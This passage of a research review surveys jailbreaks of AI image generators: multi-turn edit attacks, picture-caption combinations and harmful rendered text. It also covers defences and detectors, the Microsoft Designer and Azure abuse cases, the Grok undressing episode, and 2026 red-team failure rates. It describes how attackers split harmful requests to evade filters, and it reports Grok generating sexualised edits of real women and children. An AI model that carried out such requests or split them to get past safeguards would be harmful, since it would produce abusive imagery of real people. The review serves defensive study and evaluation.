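
The gap between the last two columns is probably inflated too, because a request seems to have counted as a success if any of its roughly seven sequences worked. The success rate per sequence is a fairer comparison, and it is still at least three times the rate of the best single-message jailbreak on every service.

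Some requests failed no matter how they were split. If each sequence had an independent 27.6% chance of success on Gemini 1.5 Pro, at least one of the seven would work for 90% of requests, but only 60% of requests succeeded.

Wang and colleagues also expanded 50 failed sequences to three to five steps, and success rose with the number of steps. They compare their 62.3% on GPT-4o with 57% for SneakyPrompt, but the 57% appears to be SneakyPrompt's published result for DALL-E 2, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

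The practical harm is smaller than the rates suggest, because about four fifths of the sequences involved written slogans, which anyone can add to a picture with ordinary editing software. The researchers reply that their method also produces harmful pictures without words, and that generated pictures are more vivid and more likely to spread. Edits to parts of the picture, rather than to words or letters, succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o but 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

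Wang and colleagues had planned to include Midjourney and Stable Diffusion but left them out because both accepted more than 85% of the harmful requests without any jailbreak.

### Describing the picture before drawing it

The researchers attribute these failures to safeguards that focus on the latest message instead of the whole conversation, and on the user's words instead of the resulting picture. Their proposed defence, Think-Twice Prompting, adds an instruction for the model to describe the picture and assess whether it is safe before generating it. In the mayor example, the description would contain the whole insult, although neither of the user's messages does.

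They tested the instruction on 40 sequences that had worked on all four services. The table gives the percentage of these sequences that each version stopped.

| Instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture | 3 | 0 | 55 | 48 | 26 |
| Judge whether it is safe | 90 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 94 |
| Do both | 93 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 97 |

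Asking for a judgement accounted for most of the difference. OpenAI's models almost always drew the picture after describing it, so they needed both the information and a reminder to consider safety.

The 97% average is promising, but Wang and colleagues did not test how often the instruction makes a service refuse harmless edits, and a service that refused everything would score 100%. They also did not let an attacker adapt to the defence. They attached the instruction to the user's message because they had no access to the services' system prompts. A company would have to put it in the system prompt, since an attacker could leave it out of their own message.

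### A harmless picture with harmless words

A single request can also divide the harm between a picture and its caption. Suppose someone puts the caption "Our manager, hard at work" under a photograph of a sleeping sloth. The photograph and the caption are each harmless alone, but together they insult the manager.

Only a check that considers the picture and the words together can distinguish the insult from harmless uses of the same photograph or caption. The photograph could appear in an article about wildlife, and the caption could appear under a picture of the manager at her desk. Separate filters that allow both uses will also allow the insult, so making them strict enough to stop it would block at least one harmless use.

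Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, tested how often image generators produce such combinations. They used GPT-4 to write prompts that describe a scene containing a sign with particular words, and removed any prompt in which the scene or the words were unsafe alone. They kept the 1,400 most strongly unsafe combinations, which covered hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography.

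They gave these prompts to nine models and had GPT-4o judge the pictures. They also used software to measure how much of the requested wording the models spelled correctly.

| Model | Unsafe pictures | Partial spelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| DALL-E 2 | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| GlyphControl | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 38.2% | 16.4% |
| SDXL | 44.4% | 18.5% |
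| DeepFloyd | 59.1% | 37.0% |
| Proteus | 62.9% | 31.4% |
| DALL-E 3 | 68.2% | 50.4% |
| OpenDalle | 69.1% | 48.4% |

Models that spelled better generally produced more unsafe pictures, since the combination of picture and words works only if people can read the words, though some misspelled signs were still offensive. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers pictures away from unwanted subjects, had the lowest rate of unsafe pictures, but the researchers attribute this mainly to its poor spelling. Larger and more advanced versions of the same model also tended to be less safe.

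DALL-E 3's rate covers only the 76.9% of pictures that got past OpenAI's safeguards, which included a chat model that rewrites prompts. If the blocked pictures are counted as safe, about 52% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture.

All of these rates depend on GPT-4o's judgments, which are fairly unreliable. On 482 pictures that the researchers labelled by hand, it correctly classified 75.7% of the safe ones and 72.9% of the unsafe ones. If its error rates were the same for every model, it would label 24.3% of pictures unsafe even for a model that produced no unsafe ones. Its figure for Safe Latent Diffusion is far below that, so its error rates must vary between models. The large differences in the table are probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

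### How the usual filters performed

Liu and colleagues tested prompt filters on the 1,400 unsafe prompts and 5,600 safe ones made by removing or replacing either the scene or the words. A filter that allowed everything would be right 80% of the time. Lists of forbidden words were right 79.1% to 79.8% of the time, depending on the category. GPT-3.5 did worse, at 72.8% to 77.3%, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored between 76.8% and 80.3%.

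Accuracy doesn't show what kind of mistakes a filter makes. In this test, a filter could also score 80% by catching every unsafe prompt and wrongly blocking 1,400 of the safe ones. But none of these filters was clearly better than having no filter.

Filters that check pictures did little better. The best of three, Q16, correctly classified 65.0% of the hate-speech pictures, compared with 59.9% for allowing everything. For physical harm, it scored 60.9%, compared with 57.5% for blocking everything.

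More capable language models and worked examples did not solve the problem for prompt filters. OpenAI's o1-preview, which is designed to reason before answering, scored at most 71.0%. The researchers also trained a filter on about 5,000 purpose-made examples, and it scored 80.0%, no better than allowing everything in the main test.

In a smaller test, the researchers sent 44 hate-speech prompts to each of three online services and requested two pictures per prompt. Midjourney rejected none of the prompts, Gen-2 rejected 4.5% and Leonardo.Ai rejected 11.4%. GPT-4o classified between 24.4% and 39.7% of the resulting pictures as unsafe.

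### Prohibited text inside a picture

Image generators can now write whole paragraphs, so they can also produce pictures in which the text itself is harmful, such as a fraudulent notice in an otherwise ordinary scene. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models with 150 harmful requests. Their attack succeeded 65.6% of the time on average and 91% of the time on Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, the most vulnerable model. The rates were 42% to 58% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and 1.5, and 62% to 70% for two of Google's Nano Banana models. GPT-4o judged the pictures, and in a check its judgments matched those of three human volunteers 92.5% of the time.

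The models often complied without a jailbreak, too. Plain requests succeeded between 19% and 34% of the time.

Additional filters helped little. The text filter LlamaGuard2 reduced the attack's success rate only from 71% to 69% on Alibaba's Qwen-Image, and an image filter reduced it from 68% to 65% on Nano Banana Pro. Ying and colleagues then had a language model assess the intent behind each prompt before generation. The model missed 36 of 100 attacks and wrongly blocked 4 of 200 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were ordinary picture captions and exam questions, so the false alarm rate could be higher for legitimate requests on sensitive subjects.

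### Checking a whole conversation

Microsoft published its response to Crescendo in April 2024. Its usual prompt filter had missed the attack because no single message was a threat. The company changed the filter to examine the entire conversation so far and reported, without giving figures, that this significantly reduced Crescendo's success even with the same detector. It also described using a separate AI system, trained on examples of attacks, to monitor conversations.

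Protection against single messages may not carry over to conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined "circuit breakers", a training method meant to interrupt harmful answers. The paper reports that various single-message attacks had succeeded against this defence an average of 3.8% of the time in earlier tests, but automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. Because the scoring program sometimes made mistakes, the researchers also confirmed five successful attacks by hand. *THRD* (2026) reports that more than 70% of multi-turn attacks got past a check of the first message.

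Longer checks need more computing power. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) gives the example of 16 messages with 256 tokens each. Language models typically use a calculation called self-attention, which compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the length:

- Checking each message separately takes 16 × 256², or about 1 million comparisons.
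- Checking the whole conversation once takes 4,096², or about 17 million.
- Checking everything again from the start after each message takes 256² × (1² + 2² + … + 16²), or about 98 million.

Storing earlier calculations avoids much of this repetition but requires memory. Self-attention is also only part of the total computation, so the total would not grow by the full factor of 94. The paper's detector saves computation by summarising each message separately and then comparing the summaries. It caught 92.1% of the attacks in a test set, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were attacks.

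In real use, the detector would raise many more false alarms for each attack it caught than it did in testing. If half of the test conversations were attacks, these results imply that it flagged about 3.9% of the harmless ones. At that rate, on a service where one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, it would flag about 43 harmless conversations for every attack it caught. It would therefore be more useful as a first screen, like Anthropic's small classifier, than as grounds for refusing.

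Reading the history can also make a harmless message look suspicious. A nurse might ask several questions about overdoses in much the same order as someone planning to cause one. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) say in *TRACE* that existing defences often refuse legitimate questions on sensitive topics. Their detector's training data included 600 sensitive but harmless conversations, along with 4,000 attacks and 2,400 ordinary conversations. Across seven sets of multi-turn attacks, their defence cut the average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best alternative.

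Results against automated attacks may not hold against people. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points to 537 human-written jailbreak conversations that used the flow of a conversation in ways automated single-message attacks did not. *SpecGuard* (2026) points out that existing detectors do not explicitly define which sequence of events makes a conversation a violation. This makes it harder to check whether they apply the intended rule.

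### Checking the finished picture

In principle, an output filter could catch both the poster about the mayor, however many edits it took, and the sloth with its caption. To do so, it would need a model that can read the words and relate them to the scene. Such models are usually larger and take more compute to run than a classifier that only detects nudity or violence.

If a user makes four edits, the service has to generate and check five pictures, even if it blocks the last one. Checking a written description before generating the picture, as in Think-Twice Prompting, avoids generating some pictures that the service would block, but writing the description also takes time and computing power.

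False alarms may be the bigger problem. A company that used GPT-4o as Liu and colleagues did would have blocked 24.3% of the safe pictures in their hand-labelled sample and missed 27.1% of the unsafe ones. The prompts behind those pictures were designed to cause trouble, so the false alarm rate would probably be lower in everyday use. Jokes, satire and protest signs would still be hard to judge, because their meaning often depends on who the people are and what has happened to them.

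Neither kind of check covers steps that a user takes elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who generated harmless pictures with a powerful closed model, then made them harmful with a model without safeguards on their own computer. The company behind the closed model would have seen only the harmless part.

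## Misuse of Microsoft's image tools, 2024–2025

The evidence about people who used Microsoft's image tools to make sexual pictures of celebrities comes from news reports, company statements and a lawsuit, and much of it consists of allegations. Nobody has published a count of their failed attempts. Researchers could count the failures in most of the tests described so far because they ran those tests themselves.

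The reports concern two Microsoft products. Designer was a free consumer tool that made pictures from written descriptions. The Azure OpenAI Service lets paying customers use OpenAI's models, including the DALL-E image generators, from their own software.

### The Taylor Swift pictures

Sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X in late January 2024. They were viewed more than 45 million times before they were removed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* page. The news site 404 Media reported that they had spread to X from a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women. The group's tools included a free Microsoft image generator, according to a passage quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. 404 Media's follow-up article, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor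 Swift*, identified the tool as Designer and mentioned the web forum 4chan as another source of the pictures.

Other accounts made the link sound firmer. The Columbia Journalism Review cited 404 Media for the claim that Designer had generated the Swift pictures. 404 Media's headline implies this too, but its text reports only that the pictures came from places where people were using Designer to make images of celebrities. Researchers quoted in NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* were 90% confident that a diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, had made the pictures. They did not try to find out where the pictures came from. Designer is a plausible source, but this evidence doesn't prove that it made the pictures that spread.

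Microsoft told 404 Media that it was investigating the reports, without confirming or denying them. It then added protections to Designer. In its statement, the company mentioned content filtering, monitoring and abuse detection only in general terms, and warned that people who repeatedly tried to break the rules could lose access.

OpenAI said that its own safeguards decline requests for a public figure by name, including Swift.

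### Shane Jones's warnings

Microsoft engineer Shane Jones began raising concerns about a related tool, Copilot Designer, before the Swift pictures spread. In December 2023 Jones, a principal software engineering lead, discovered that he could get past some of the safeguards on the image generator, which ran on DALL-E 3, according to the news site Capital Brief. In January 2024 he suggested that DALL-E 3 had security weaknesses that made violent or sexually explicit pictures easy to create. He also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to warn the public, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

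In March 2024 Jones published letters to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. He wrote that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused. He also criticised Microsoft for marketing the tool as safe, including for children.

Besides jailbreaks, Jones's letters discussed harmful content generated in response to harmless requests, which he described as one of the most concerning risks. According to the television station WHDH, he wrote that the tool sometimes added a sexually objectified woman when he asked for a picture of a car accident. OpenAI had noticed a similar tendency in an early version of DALL-E 3.

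Jones's job included testing Microsoft's products for weaknesses, and he said he had spent months on Copilot Designer and DALL-E 3. His examples therefore draw on experience, but they don't show how often the safeguards failed. Microsoft replied that it had recommended he use its "robust internal reporting channels", according to Fortune (2024).

None of these accounts links the weakness Jones found to the Swift pictures. But Jones said that by March he had been pressing his concerns for three months, so he began well before the pictures appeared.

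### The lawsuit over Azure

The second episode involved stolen access as well as attempts to get around safeguards. Microsoft discovered the misuse in July 2024, according to the security news site teiss. In December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court unsealed the papers in January 2025. They showed that a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website that it called instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

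By February, Microsoft believed it had identified several of those involved. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam as defendants, along with seven unidentified users. It alleges that the defendants used stolen customer credentials and custom-built software to enter the Azure OpenAI Service, got around its safeguards and generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

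Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the company's blog post published with the complaint, says members collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources, then resold access with detailed instructions. It divides the group into three roles.

| Role | What Microsoft alleges they did | People its chart places in the role |
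|---|---|---|
| Creators | Developed the tools | Yuen and an unnamed person in the United States |
| Providers | Modified the tools and supplied them, often with several levels of service and payment | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn and unnamed people in Austria and the United States |
| Users | Generated the images | Unnamed people in several countries |

The blog post calls all four named defendants primary developers of the tools, but the chart lists three of them as providers. A provider may have modified the software without being able to write it from scratch.

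The complaint accuses four of the seven users of making abusive images of celebrities. The other three allegedly gained access to Microsoft's systems but did not appear to make anything that broke its rules. Someone with stolen credentials can get into the service but still has to get past its safeguards to produce forbidden images.

In its lawsuit, Microsoft relies on federal laws against computer intrusion, trademark misuse and racketeering, on two claims under Virginia law, and on a section of copyright law that covers getting around technical protections. It summarises the case as being about people who broke into its computers with stolen credentials. A ruling in its favour might therefore establish little about jailbreaking a service from one's own account, which normally breaks the provider's terms but involves no theft.

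None of the four named defendants appears to live in the United States. Microsoft argues that the court has jurisdiction because they relied on internet companies based in Virginia and copied images to a computer there. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again. It also located someone in Florida, whom it did not name, and said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

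All of this remains Microsoft's account. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which are early measures rather than a trial verdict. Microsoft's public list of cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, mentions arrests linked to one other operation and prison sentences linked to another. Its entry for Storm-2139 covers the seizure but no arrest or judgment. The list runs to June 2026 and doesn't make clear whether the lawsuit is still open.

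Microsoft kept the pictures and prompts out of its court filings to stop them from spreading further. This protects the people shown but prevents outsiders from checking how the safeguards performed or how many requests they blocked.

Microsoft presents the group's reaction to the lawsuit as evidence of a powerful deterrent. After the seizure, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details about Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed those lawyers to blame others. The messages show that the lawsuit alarmed people, but Microsoft gives no figures showing whether misuse fell.

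### Borrowed skill

Sharing and resale let people make pictures without working out for themselves how to get past the safeguards. In the network Microsoft describes, building the software took skill, but customers could follow instructions. One of the emails to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users. The sender was anonymous and may have wanted to harm a rival, so the number is only a hint of the possible scale.

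Copied DAN prompts had already let people use a jailbreak without understanding it. The alleged Azure scheme also gave its users access to other people's accounts. SneakyPrompt's researchers had to pay for every DALL-E 2 query, including failed ones, whereas queries made with stolen credentials are billed to the account's owner. Microsoft had warned Designer users that they could lose access, but that threat is a weaker deterrent to someone who can switch to another stolen account.

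A company can cut off many users of paid access at once by seizing the seller's website or cancelling the stolen credentials, which it can't do to people who copy a prompt. Microsoft did both, according to teiss, which also reports evidence that the group had targeted services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Customers might have been able to switch to another company's model.

If better safeguards raise the time needed to find a jailbreak from minutes to hours, a tool's developer has to do the extra work only once for all the customers. Stronger safeguards still help, because fewer people can develop the tool and repairing it after each update takes more work.

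### Grok and the question of whether users needed a jailbreak

Around the start of 2026, users of X got its chatbot Grok to edit photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes users simply prompting Grok to do this. If a service carries out a plain request, the user hasn't jailbroken it, because there was no working safeguard to get past. Some users may have disguised their requests, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they generally had to.

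The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", as reported in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of the people in these images, 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and its estimates are bound to be uncertain near 18. "Minimal attire" can include swimwear and adults who had agreed to the picture, so the 53% doesn't measure how many images were abusive.

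On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal, and it limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. RPC treats the editing ban as separate from the block by location, while another law firm, Crowell & Moring, says the ban applies to all users, but only where such editing is illegal.

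By then, regulators had started to act:

- Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, according to ICTbusiness' *UK Opens Probe into X and Grok*.
- Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It welcomed X's changes three days later but kept the investigation open, as Ofcom (2026) announced. It can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater.
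- The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of annual global turnover.

Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that the EU law requires X to assess and reduce the risks of its services. The regulators were therefore asking whether X had taken adequate precautions, and they did not need to show that any user had defeated a safeguard.

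### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, publishes some of the most widely used figures on AI-generated abuse. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (March 2026).

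Reports received by the charity that contained such material rose much faster, by 154%, from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images, so the number of reports can grow at a very different rate from the number of images.

Of the 3,443 AI-generated videos that analysts assessed, 65% fell into the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of other videos (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

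In the first six months of 2026, children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). They used Report Remove, a service run by the foundation and the children's helpline Childline. The reports are based on what the children suspected, and some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

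None of these figures shows how many images came from jailbroken services. People can also make such images with tools built without safeguards, or with open-weight models whose filters they have switched off, and better defences on Microsoft's or OpenAI's services would not prevent this. The foundation published its March figures alongside a poll in which 82% of UK adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design.

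### What the EU will require of providers

A regulation that the EU published in July 2026 addresses both such tools and services whose safeguards are too weak. It adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, as summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

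One prohibition covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. It applies to still images, video and audio. The law firm Cooley notes that consent must be explicit, informed, freely given and specific to the use. Agreeing to appear in an ordinary photograph would therefore not be enough.

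The prohibition treats providers, the companies that put a system on the market, differently from deployers, who use it. Under the text negotiators agreed in May, a provider may not sell a system in the EU for the purpose of making such content or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

The first rule is aimed at apps that advertise that they can remove clothes from photographs. A general image generator such as Designer would normally come under the second, so its provider would need safeguards even if almost all of its customers made harmless pictures.

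The word "reasonable" implies that one successful jailbreak would not automatically put a provider in breach. A service that carried out plain requests, as Grok reportedly did, would be much harder to defend. The difficult cases lie in between, such as when a provider learns of a widely shared jailbreak and takes weeks to respond. For open-weight models, regulators will have to decide what a provider could reasonably have done before users downloaded the model and removed its safeguards.

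## Tests of the image generators of 2026

From December 2026, EU regulators will have to judge whether an image generator's safeguards are reasonable, which depends partly on how often they fail. Published failure rates for 2026 image generators range from about 1% to 74%. Much of that gap comes from differences in how testers attacked the systems and what they counted as a failure.

### What replaced DALL-E

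OpenAI has withdrawn DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, which researchers attacked in many of the earlier studies. OpenAI told developers in its *Deprecation Reminder* that they would lose access to both on 12 May 2026, and the technology news site Notebookcheck confirms that they did. DALL-E stayed in ChatGPT after that date, and OpenAI scheduled its removal there for 30 August, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. OpenAI's help page *Is DALL·E 3 available through an API?* still listed the model as available but due for removal, and seems to be out of date.

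OpenAI's current generators belong to the GPT-Image series, which ChatGPT users know as ChatGPT Images. Version 2.5, from September 2026, comes as two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI already recommends version 2.6 of both to developers using older models, so the tests described here don't cover its newest generators.

Google's generators are called Nano Banana. Google released Nano Banana 2, formally named Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, in February 2026 and has since released Nano Banana 2.1.

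### The safeguards that OpenAI and Google describe

OpenAI uses layered checks on requests and finished pictures. It also analyses uploaded pictures together with the user's instructions, to catch harmful edits that neither would reveal alone. The company warns that Images 2.5 makes more realistic pictures than its predecessor and, without safeguards, could produce more convincing deepfakes.

Other measures take effect after a user has made a picture. OpenAI monitors how people use the service over time and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of seeking help with biological weapons. It also labels pictures with C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and with SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed. These labels can help people recognise a generated picture.

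Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists similar measures for Nano Banana 2. Google filtered the training data, trained the model with feedback from people and other models, and added safety filters to the product. Specialist teams tried to break the safeguards, and evaluators from outside the development team assessed the model. Google's policies prohibit sexually explicit content, child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and content that encourages suicide or other dangerous acts.

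OpenAI publishes failure rates from its own tests. Google's document describes what the company tried to prevent but contains no failure rates, so readers can't tell how often those efforts succeeded.

### White Circle's automated search

In *RISE* (2026), Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues at White Circle, an AI security company, tested how often commercial image generators would draw nude women when a program searched for ways around their safeguards. They focused on female nudity because every service they tested prohibits it, and because people agree on it more often than on violence or hate.

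For each model, the program could request 2,500 pictures during its search. In a second stage it requested up to 1,500 more, using only the approaches that had worked best. It requested three pictures per prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one was explicit. An automated judge scored the pictures, and people then checked which ones were really explicit.

| Model | Search stage: judge | Search stage: confirmed by people | Second stage: judge | Second stage: confirmed by people |
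|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 11.84% | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 10.28% | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 2.32% | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10% | 40.1% | not reported | not reported |

Three figures reported in the press match the last column: 13.3% for DALL-E 3, 9.5% for Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. They are the least favourable results for the developers because they assume an attacker who has already finished a long search. The team tested GPT-Image-2 with its stricter, default moderation setting.

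The rates per picture are lower. If each of the three pictures had the same independent chance of being explicit, DALL-E 3's chance per picture would be

1 − (1 − 0.1333)^(1/3) = 4.7%

The same calculation gives 3.3% for Nano Banana 2 and 1.1% for GPT-Image-2. After the search, an attacker would need about 31 prompts, or 92 pictures, for each success against GPT-Image-2, which would be tedious by hand but easy with a program.

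The samples were fairly small. With three pictures per prompt, 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts, so 3.27% is at most about 16 successful prompts. GPT-Image-2 almost certainly resisted this attack better than the other models, but the gap between DALL-E 3 and Nano Banana 2 could be due to chance.

Some news reports attributed the 13% rate to the wrong product. Infobae's headline, *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), for example, attributes it to ChatGPT. The figure is for DALL-E 3, which OpenAI has withdrawn, and White Circle's program accessed that model through a developer API, not ChatGPT.

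Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested four other subjects. For most of these, people checked only a sample of the pictures, and the team estimated the success rate as

estimated rate = share of prompts the judge flagged × share of its flags that people confirmed in the sample

For hateful pictures from GPT-Image-2, the judge flagged 51.7% of prompts and people confirmed about 60% of the sampled flags, which gives 31.0%.

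| Subject | DALL-E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2's safeguards were therefore much weaker against hateful and violent pictures than against nudity. Nano Banana 2 did far worse than DALL-E 3 on self-injury, even though the researchers used a different prompt-writing model for DALL-E 3 because the usual one found too little. These estimates are less certain than the nudity figures because only one person labelled the sample for hate and suicide on the two newer models.

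### How the team checked its judge

An automated search program keeps whatever its judge scores highly. If the judge wrongly scores a harmless picture as a violation, the program learns to produce more pictures like it.

To measure this problem, the team labelled about 1,300 pictures by hand as harmless or weak, borderline, or explicit, and counted only the explicit ones as violations. They then compared these labels with the verdicts of several automated judges. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that the human labels confirmed, and recall is the share of the explicit pictures that it caught. These are the results for nudity on DALL-E 3:

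| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with White Circle's criteria | 67% | 70% |
| InternVL2 | 35% | 79% |
| Q16 | 27% | 57% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% | 11% |
| NudeNet | 67% | 8% |

Researchers had used the last four in earlier studies. NudeNet missed 92% of the explicit pictures, and about two thirds of InternVL2's flags were false alarms. White Circle's chosen judge was better, but a third of its flags were wrong, so the team had people confirm the main results.

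The researchers then rescored some older attacks. RPG-RT had succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts according to NudeNet, but White Circle's judge found three explicit pictures among 990 attempts. Another method's success rate fell from 100% to zero. SneakyPrompt, the 2023 attack on DALL-E 2, produced no confirmed nudity on DALL-E 3, and neither did Perception-Guided Jailbreak, which had got 72% of its prompts past DALL-E 3's checks in an earlier study.

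Different ways of counting successes explain only part of these sharp drops. The earlier 72% included every prompt that passed the checks, whatever the picture showed. OpenAI may also have blocked the older methods since then. White Circle's versions of the attacks might also be weaker than the originals, although its versions of SneakyPrompt and Perception-Guided Jailbreak came within a few points of the published results on models that the team ran itself.

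Zheng and colleagues published JANUS, an automated attack, in 2026. White Circle rebuilt it without the original code, and the rebuilt version got past lightly guarded generators but not DALL-E 3. Attackers can also profile a service's defences, working out what checks it runs before trying to get past them.

White Circle's own figures have weaknesses. Members of the research team labelled the pictures, and a security company has an interest in finding failures. But people seem to have reviewed only pictures the judge had flagged, and the judge missed about 30% of the explicit pictures from DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-2 in the labelled sample. The true rates for those models may therefore be somewhat higher than the confirmed ones.

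### Whether the newest models do worse

The main results in the *RISE* paper cover models up to GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2. White Circle later tested their successors. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* gives rates of 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1, each more than double the rate for the previous model. EURweb relied on another outlet, Startup Fortune, for these figures. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* also reports that White Circle found both newer systems much easier to get past.

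The size of the change is less certain. EURweb compares the new rates with 3.3% and 9.5%, which count only successes that people confirmed, but doesn't state whether people also confirmed the new successes. If the new rates came straight from the automated judge, they should be compared with 5.1% and 15.8%, and the increases would be much smaller. The search also depends partly on chance, so its success rate may vary between runs.

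By contrast, Flare did better than Images 2.0 in OpenAI's own test, though OpenAI did not find the difference statistically significant. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to produce sexual pictures, Flare showed an unsafe picture in 1.04% of cases and Images 2.0 in 2.07%. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, with two failures for Flare and four for Images 2.0.

Both results could be right, because OpenAI gave every model the same prompts, while White Circle's program searches for each model's weaknesses. A new model might resist familiar prompts a little better and still have more weaknesses for a search to find. OpenAI also tested its complete system, including the checks on a request before it reaches the image generator. The API that developers use may not apply all the checks that ChatGPT does.

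White Circle suggests two explanations for the higher rates, according to Watson. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, including an attacker's. Or the companies may have put more effort into new capabilities than into securing them. Nobody has tested either explanation. A change in the filters could also raise the rates, whether or not the developer intended it.

The developers could investigate this by swapping the filters between the old and new models. If each model's failure rate stayed about the same, the filters would be an unlikely cause. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they can only use each model with its own filters.

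OpenAI and Google did not initially respond when the technology site Ars Technica asked about the findings, Watson reports. White Circle had shared its results with some AI companies through personal contacts, according to Infobae. It has withheld its successful prompts but plans to release the attack program so that developers can repeat the tests. Its founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent testing because AI companies now set their own standards and publish their own results.

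### Hand-written prompts in the Nottingham study

In a 2026 study of low-effort attacks, Mustafa and colleagues at the University of Nottingham wrote prompts in ordinary language, as any user could, without using a search program. They grouped the prompts into five styles and report 150 attempts with each style on each of four services.

| Service | Least successful style | Most successful style |
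|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 50.00% | 71.33% |
| Sora (OpenAI) | 49.33% | 74.00% |
| Grok (xAI) | 54.00% | 73.67% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 51.33% | 69.33% |

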